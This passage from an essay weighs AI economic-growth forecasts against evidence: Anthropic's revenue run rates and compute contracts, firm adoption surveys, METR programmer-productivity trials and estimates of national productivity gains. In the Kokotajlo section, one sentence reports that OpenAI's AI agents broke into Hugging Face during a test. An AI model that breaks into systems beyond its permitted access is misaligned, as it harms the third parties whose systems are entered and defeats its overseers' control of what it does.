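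Kokotajlo and Patel came closer to agreement once Kokotajlo separated robots from nanotechnology. Kokotajlo was fairly confident that a self-sufficient robot economy would take about a year. He was much less sure about more exotic inventions, which he said could take a century without affecting his main argument. When pressed for his own date for the robot economy, Patel guessed 2040, assuming superintelligence in early 2028 and a president eager to use it. That is about twelve years, compared with Kokotajlo's one, but Patel made the guess on the spot and said he would need to work through the numbers. His estimate is also shorter than the roughly twenty years Kokotajlo attributed to Narayanan, even though Patel is sceptical about nearly every step.

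### Kokotajlo in 2026

By August 2026, Kokotajlo was making a stronger claim about growth. He told Lawfare that the economy could double every year or faster even if AI stopped improving at the human level. The slowdown he recommends, set out in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and he expects that countries would still want to limit themselves to about one doubling a year. (The size of the economy doubles, not its growth rate. At present it grows by 3 or 4% a year.)

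His reason resembles Korinek's. If machines can do practically everything a worker does, the workforce grows as fast as factories can make machines. This argument doesn't need a superintelligence that outperforms Musk, so the doubtful division by three or five matters less, but it depends more on the robots being able to do nearly all the work. If people still had to do even a few essential tasks, those tasks would be the weak link in Jones and Tonetti's sense.

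Kokotajlo's median date for the arrival of the key AI capabilities had also shifted, to 2030 in late 2025 and back to about 2028 by August. But he had become somewhat less sure that governments would race. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July, he cut the odds that the United States would simply go as fast as possible from 30% to 20%. He was also encouraged that 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition saying governments should be able to slow AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it.

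The 20% isn't his probability of a fast rebuild, because one could also happen under two of the other policies he considers possible. Both would slow American companies by only a few months to keep them ahead of China, and a government that adopted either would still want to stay ahead, which is the motive he expects to make it clear away the rules.

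## What do revenue, adoption and productivity figures show so far?

Amodei's claim that AI spreads fast but not instantly is easier to check than a forecast about robot factories, because he supported it with Anthropic's revenue and guessed what would happen next. He told Patel that yearly revenue had grown from nothing to $100 million during 2023, to $1 billion during 2024 and to $9–10 billion during 2025. He expected this growth to slow somewhat in 2026, since "the GDP is only so large".

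### Did the curve bend?

His figures are *run rates*, which usually means a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. When a company is growing quickly, its run rate is higher than its revenue over the past year. Anthropic's revenue for all of 2023 was only $41 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. But run rates are the best way to follow changes within a year.

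| Date | Run rate | Average monthly growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | 39% |
| End of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | 18% |
| 30 September 2026 | $71 billion | Under 5% |
| 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | 14% |

The first two figures come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and the third comes from one unnamed source who spoke to Reuters. The last two, from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, are the most reliable because they come from Anthropic's filings before its November IPO.

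Growth clearly slowed after May. Revenue would have multiplied about fifty times in a year at the pace of the first five months, but would multiply less than four times at the average pace since then. Still, revenue was so far ahead of the earlier trend of tenfold annual growth by the spring that it could end the year close to that trend. Two more months like October would take the run rate to about $100 billion, the figure Amodei gave Patel for the end of 2026 if tenfold growth continued.

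Anthropic's quarterly results also show the slowdown. Revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third, to $17 billion, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

Most explanations for the slowdown involve competition between AI companies rather than a shortage of willing customers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) blames a period of weaker quality in Anthropic's models, at a time when OpenAI's new model Astra impressed people. Nolan notes that price cuts and discounts also cost Anthropic about $600 million between the two quarters. A bank that moves its programmers from Claude to Astra reduces Anthropic's revenue without using any less AI, so one company's sales are a poor guide to small changes in the speed of diffusion. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and the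 October figure is consistent with that.

Amodei's broader claim has held up well. Few companies of this size have grown ninefold in ten months, and that growth is hard to reconcile with the view that AI must take forty years to spread, as electric motors did. But $81 billion is about 0.07% of a world economy of $118 trillion. Someone who expects little economic change before the 2040s can accept every number in the table, because a product can grow very fast for years and still be too small to matter to the world economy.

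Revenue can't keep growing tenfold a year for much longer. At that rate it would reach 7% of today's world economy in two years, and even at fourfold growth it would get there in less than three and a half. Either growth slows a great deal before 2030 or AI becomes one of the largest items in world spending.

### Old customers spending more

The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The filing also reports *net revenue retention* of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much. Total revenue grew about thirteenfold over the same period, so perhaps two-thirds of it came from those customers.

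The firms that adopted AI first are the best place to look for a diffusion lag. If they had found that the models lacked something essential, most of them would have cut back after a trial. Instead they bought more, which suggests that firms that have barely started may do the same. Patel could reasonably answer that nearly all of the early adopters are buying help with programming, where he already agrees that AI is useful. Demand for Claude Code in particular has driven Anthropic's growth, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

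Some of the revenue isn't evidence of diffusion. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. Mint thinks these probably include other AI companies that train their own models on Claude's answers. The five largest customers also supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (News, 2026). If some of those five resell Claude inside their own products, more people benefit than the customer list shows, but the spending also depends more on a few companies' decisions.

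Anthropic's accounting also makes its revenue hard to compare with its rivals' revenue. Futurum Group points out that Anthropic reports revenue gross, counting everything the customer pays, including any share that goes to a partner. Companies that report net leave that share out. The choice of method affects the size of the revenue figure much more than its growth.

Revenue measures what customers pay, not what they gain. Anthropic would record the same revenue from a firm that saves five dollars for every dollar it spends on Claude as from one that spends the same amount on experiments its managers will cancel next year.

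### Why Amodei doesn't order more computers

Amodei's orders for computing power look modest beside his forecasts. In a December 2025 interview that Fortune (2026) quoted, he said he would rather have "the largest revenue than the largest data center". He has to order data centres before he knows what revenue will be, and the contracts run for years. Enough computing power to match $1 trillion of revenue at the end of 2027 would cost $1 trillion a year for five years.

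Starting from $10 billion at the beginning of 2026, three paths lead to very different positions when that bill arrives:

- If revenue grows tenfold in both years, it reaches $1 trillion and Anthropic can pay.
- If it grows fivefold in both years, it reaches $250 billion.
- If the tenfold growth comes a year late, it reaches only $100 billion.

On the second path, Anthropic would be $750 billion short each year. At the end of September 2026, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover that gap for less than three months.

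Amodei also gave Patel a simplified model of an AI company, using made-up numbers. The company spends $100 billion a year on computing, half to serve customers and half to train new models. Customers pay it $150 billion, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. Revenue could therefore fall a third short of the plan before the company lost money. If revenue grows tenfold a year, it rises by half in about two months, so a delay of little more than two months would wipe out the profit. At threefold growth, the company could bear a delay of four or five months.

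So his caution is very weak evidence of how long a lag he expects. Someone who expected trillions in revenue one year after powerful AI arrived, but thought he could be off by six months, would have to hold back, and so would someone who expected to wait ten years.

When Patel pressed him, Amodei described what he considered the slow end of the plausible range. In that scenario, the "country of geniuses" arrives in 2028, when the industry's revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue reaches the trillions two years later. He found it hard to see how reaching the trillions could take until after 2030. Earlier in the interview he had said the lag could be as long as five years, though he was sceptical. That would put it in 2033, so the two statements are consistent only if he gives the five-year case very little weight. He seems to expect a lag of one or two years.

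Patel also questioned why a company with a country of geniuses would have to wait for customers. If JPMorgan didn't want them, he said, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on better AI. Amodei asked in reply how much more a company would gain from $1 trillion of computing a year than from $300 billion. In his view, each extra dollar spent on training buys less improvement than the last. Patel said the gain would be large if a competitor was spending the trillion. He is right about the competition, but Amodei's argument is about cash. A drug company run by AI may be enormously valuable but have nothing to sell during its first trial, while the data-centre bills are due every month.

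Later filings show that by November 2026 Anthropic had committed to spend $900.9 billion, almost all of it on computing. NDTV Profit reports that about $451.6 billion of this falls before the end of 2030, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) adds that much of the rest extends through 2045. The spending through 2030 averages about $106 billion a year. In Amodei's simplified model, that much computing supports about $160 billion of revenue, only twice the October run rate.

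These contracts are a minimum, because Anthropic can sign more each year, and Mint mentions another $150–175 billion of agreements without fixed amounts. But they fit what he told Patel about preparing for hundreds of billions in revenue rather than trillions. He expects the industry as a whole to spend much more. By his rough figures, AI companies are building 10 to 15 gigawatts of data centres in 2026, and that amount will triple each year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion a gigawatt, that would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year, and whoever paid for it would have to expect customers for the capacity.

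Ordering too little computing capacity also costs money, as it did for Anthropic in 2026. In the first nine months, its revenue was about 13 times as high as a year earlier, while its spending on computing was only about 4.3 times as high. To keep up with demand, the company bought capacity on short contracts, which it says cost significantly more. Its adjusted operating margin fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third. It also went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, but Nolan reports that the third quarter included a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, which is more than the loss. Losing four points of margin is minor compared with bankruptcy, so Amodei's reasoning looks sound even though he underestimated demand.

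Investors seem to expect something similar. The stock market valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion on 19 November, the company's first day of trading. A mature company valued at 25 times its yearly profit would need $80 billion of profit to be worth that much, or $320 billion of revenue at a 25% margin. It would need somewhat more if investors have to wait several years for those profits. The price doesn't require trillions in revenue, let alone an economy that doubles every year.

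### Firms, hours and profits

Surveys of firms and workers suggest much slower diffusion than Anthropic's accounts do. The surveys measure different things, though people often quote them as if they were interchangeable. One measures how many firms use AI at all, another how much of the working day people spend using it, and a third whether it has changed the firm's results.

The US Census Bureau measures AI adoption by businesses in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It originally asked whether a business had used AI in producing goods or services, and about 10% said yes in the autumn of 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI use in any part of the business, and the share rose to about 18% within a few weeks. Because the question changed, the rise doesn't show that adoption nearly doubled.

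In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming asked Americans how many of their working hours they spent using generative AI, which produces text, code or images. For *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey asked companies about *agents*, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, and about any effect of AI on their operating profit.

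| What the figure measures | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that use AI for anything | 18% (November 2025) | 22% (July 2026) |
| Firms with over $1 billion in revenue that are scaling up agents | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) |
| Working hours in which Americans use generative AI | 4.1% (November 2024) | 5.7% (August 2025) |
| Firms that report any effect on operating profit | About 37% (2025) | 37% (2026) |

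The Census figure rose by half a percentage point a month. At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI in the spring of 2031. They may reach that share sooner, because new technologies often spread faster after the first fifth of their users have adopted them. Anthropic's sales grew about sevenfold between the end of 2025 and the end of July, while the share of firms using AI grew by less than a quarter. Most of the extra spending must therefore have come from firms that were already using AI, as the retention figure also suggests.

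The Census survey counts a two-person bakery and a national bank as one business each, which helps explain both results. Most American firms are small, and many have little office work to automate. The survey also counts a firm as using AI if its owner asks a chatbot to write an advertisement once a month. It is a good measure of how far AI has spread through the ordinary economy, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor care about, but it provides almost no evidence on whether a few thousand large firms are changing how they work.

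Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to measure adoption by hours of use. Their original essay discussed an earlier survey by Bick and his colleagues, which made headlines for finding that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it rarely, and it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI makes people about 25% more productive in those hours, the productivity gain across the economy is between 0.125% and 0.875%. Using the August 2025 figure of 5.7% of working hours, the same calculation gives about 1.4%.

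This is good evidence that the number of users is a poor measure of economic change, but weaker evidence about the speed of change, because the share of hours grew by about 40% in nine months. Hours are also becoming a worse measure as agents improve. An engineer who spends ten minutes instructing an agent that then works for six hours is counted as using AI for ten minutes. If most AI work moved to agents, the hours could stay flat or even fall while AI did far more. Revenue would reflect that change, since customers who pay by usage pay for all six hours. Such customers accounted for about four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue growth in 2026.

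McKinsey's results are the hardest to reconcile with fast diffusion. Many more large firms were scaling up agents than a year earlier, but the share of firms that saw any effect on profit didn't change. This closely fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which firms buy a new technology before they have reorganised around it. Patel could use the same result to argue that the agents don't work well enough.

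But firms could only answer the profit question with yes or no, so a company whose savings rose from 1% of its costs to 5% would have given the same answer in both years. Competition can also keep real gains from showing up in profits. If every insurer cut the cost of handling claims and passed the saving on to drivers, the drivers would be better off but no insurer would report higher profits. And the firms that began scaling up agents in 2026 had hardly had time to benefit. If the share answering yes were still flat in 2028, after two more years of heavy spending, that would be much stronger evidence that the gains are small.

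### What programmers get done

AI has spread furthest in programming, so higher output should appear there first. Amodei warned Patel that people confuse several milestones. AI might write 90% of the lines of code, then all of them. It might then do 90% of the whole job, including testing and writing memos, and later all of today's tasks. Firms would need 90% fewer programmers only after that. In 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would soon write 90% of the lines. He says this has happened at Anthropic and at some of its customers, but he calls it "a very weak criterion".

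Patel agreed that it was weak. Compilers, which turn a programmer's text into machine instructions, have written the final version of nearly all software for decades. He asked where the "renaissance of software" was. If programmers were so much more productive, he would expect many new products and features that nobody could have built before.

Anthropic's filing shows that code output can grow much faster than engineers' usefulness. By the third quarter of 2026, its average engineer was contributing 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, Mint reports. In June, Clark had said on Odd Lots that the increase was about eightfold. Engineers are unlikely to have become five times as useful over the summer. The company's staff also grew by about 170%, to 5,300, over the year to September, even though AI writes over 90% of its code.

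Experiments can measure productivity better than counts of code can. Patel cited one against Amodei, METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Before starting, they expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterward they thought it had cut the time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

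Patel described this as a 20% fall in the work that the programmers merged, which isn't quite right. METR measured time per task, and a task that takes 19% longer means about 16% less work in a day. His main point still holds. The programmers misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points and got its direction wrong, so a company's staff saying that AI makes them faster isn't proof that it does.

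The result is now dated, because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which came out before Claude Code was widely available. They also knew their projects so well that an assistant could add little. A small trial under those conditions can't show how AI affected the average programmer's productivity in 2025, let alone how it does in late 2026.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools, and described the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Tasks took 18% less time with AI for programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for new recruits, but both estimates were uncertain enough to include no effect. Programmers' reluctance to work without AI, even for pay, also complicated the experiment, and 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks because METR might require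 them to do those tasks without it.

If programmers hold back the tasks where AI helps most, the experiment underestimates the benefit. METR therefore thinks the real gain is probably larger than its figures suggest, but it can't say by how much. Programmers' reluctance to submit those tasks is some evidence that AI is useful, although the first trial showed that programmers can enjoy a tool that slows them down. That result is also a reason to be cautious about the gains that technical workers reported in METR's survey.

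Even a reliable measurement of time per task wouldn't answer Patel's question about the renaissance. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang looked at software releases and downloads as well as coding activity. As MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

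Amdahl's law could explain the drop from 180% to 30%. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release and goes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. Then the whole process goes

1 / (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8) ≈ 1.3 times as fast.

Since programmers also spend time on design, testing, review and meetings, 36% is a believable share. This supports Narayanan's view that when one step gets faster, a slower one soon limits the whole process. But if he were wrong about the other steps, and AI also made design and testing twice as fast, the same formula shows that releases would rise by about 120% instead of 30%.

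A slow step in production explains the download figures less easily. Users have limited time and may already have a program that does the job, so a 30% increase in releases may mostly divide the same audience among more products, which would limit total downloads rather than delay them. Users may also take a year or two to find good new software, or the extra releases may be minor updates. Download figures also leave out software that people write only for themselves, such as a small tool an accountant builds with Claude for her own office, even if it saves her many hours.

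Kokotajlo has less at stake in these figures than the other guests do, because software downloads don't measure research inside the AI companies.

### From time saved to national productivity

McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, estimated on Odd Lots that current models could raise annual American labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points for a decade (transcript by The Transcript Desk). That would roughly double the recent growth rate of labour productivity, which is output per hour of work.

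*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Anthropic, 2025) bases the estimate on 100,000 conversations with Claude. Claude judged how long the task in each one would have taken without AI. A research brief might take a person several days and Claude a few minutes, but AI can save little time on reading a medical scan because a specialist already does it quickly. McCrory's team then used a standard result called *Hulten's theorem* to weight each saving by the task's share of the economy and added them up. Acemoglu used much the same method in 2024 to get 0.07 points a year.

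McCrory's figure is about 25 times as large as Acemoglu's because McCrory assumes that AI helps with many more tasks and saves much more time on each. The time savings are the weakest part of the estimate. They are based on the model's estimates of how long people would have taken without it, and they leave out the time people spend checking and correcting its work. Programmers in METR's first trial also believed that AI had saved them time, when it had actually slowed them down.

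The ten years are not a finding either. McCrory assumes that this is how long today's models and habits of use will take to spread through the economy. The total gain is about 20%, and the yearly figure depends entirely on how long people take to realise it:

| Time for today's models to spread | Added growth per year |
|---|---|
| 2 years | About 9 points |
| 10 years (McCrory) | 1.8 points |
| 30 years | 0.6 points |

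The figure in the last row is very close to Cowen's half a percentage point, so Cowen and McCrory could agree about what current AI can do and disagree only about the lag. Amodei's lag of one or two years begins with a far more capable system, so he isn't committed to the figure in the first row. Still, McCrory, Anthropic's own economist, uses a ten-year lag for models that already exist. His estimate also assumes that the models stop improving, so it is too low if they keep improving.

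The official statistics can't yet show who is right. McCrory said that labour productivity growth had remained "modestly strong" since the pandemic, but that *total factor productivity*, which measures how much output a country gets from its workers and equipment together, was "sending the opposite signal". It looked weaker still after adjusting for how intensively firms were using their equipment. When labour productivity rises and total factor productivity doesn't, the usual explanation is that workers have more equipment. An economy spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres could easily show this pattern before AI has made anybody's work more efficient.

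People who expect large gains can attribute weak productivity figures to the early stage of adoption. Firms that adopt a new technology spend a lot of time retraining staff and rebuilding their systems, and the statistics count the cost of that time but not the value of what it creates. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises. The J-curve plausibly explains the present figures, but because it makes weak productivity compatible with a coming boom, it shouldn't persuade anyone unless productivity eventually rises.

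Employment figures are just as hard to interpret. In March 2026, McCrory's team found that young workers were having somewhat more trouble finding jobs in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. But Weisenthal pointed out that employers had hired unusually heavily for those jobs in 2021, and McCrory mentioned a recent paper that attributes the trouble to remote work instead.

Comparing industries may be a better way to find an early effect than watching the national total. If AI is raising productivity, then productivity in the industries that use it most should be rising above its pre-pandemic trend. McCrory thinks he sees signs of this, but he had not published the analysis when he described it, and he couldn't remember on air which industries stood out. Clark expects clearer evidence within a year or two, by which time he said he would probably be showing a policymaker a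 graph of some part of the economy that had suddenly become very steep.
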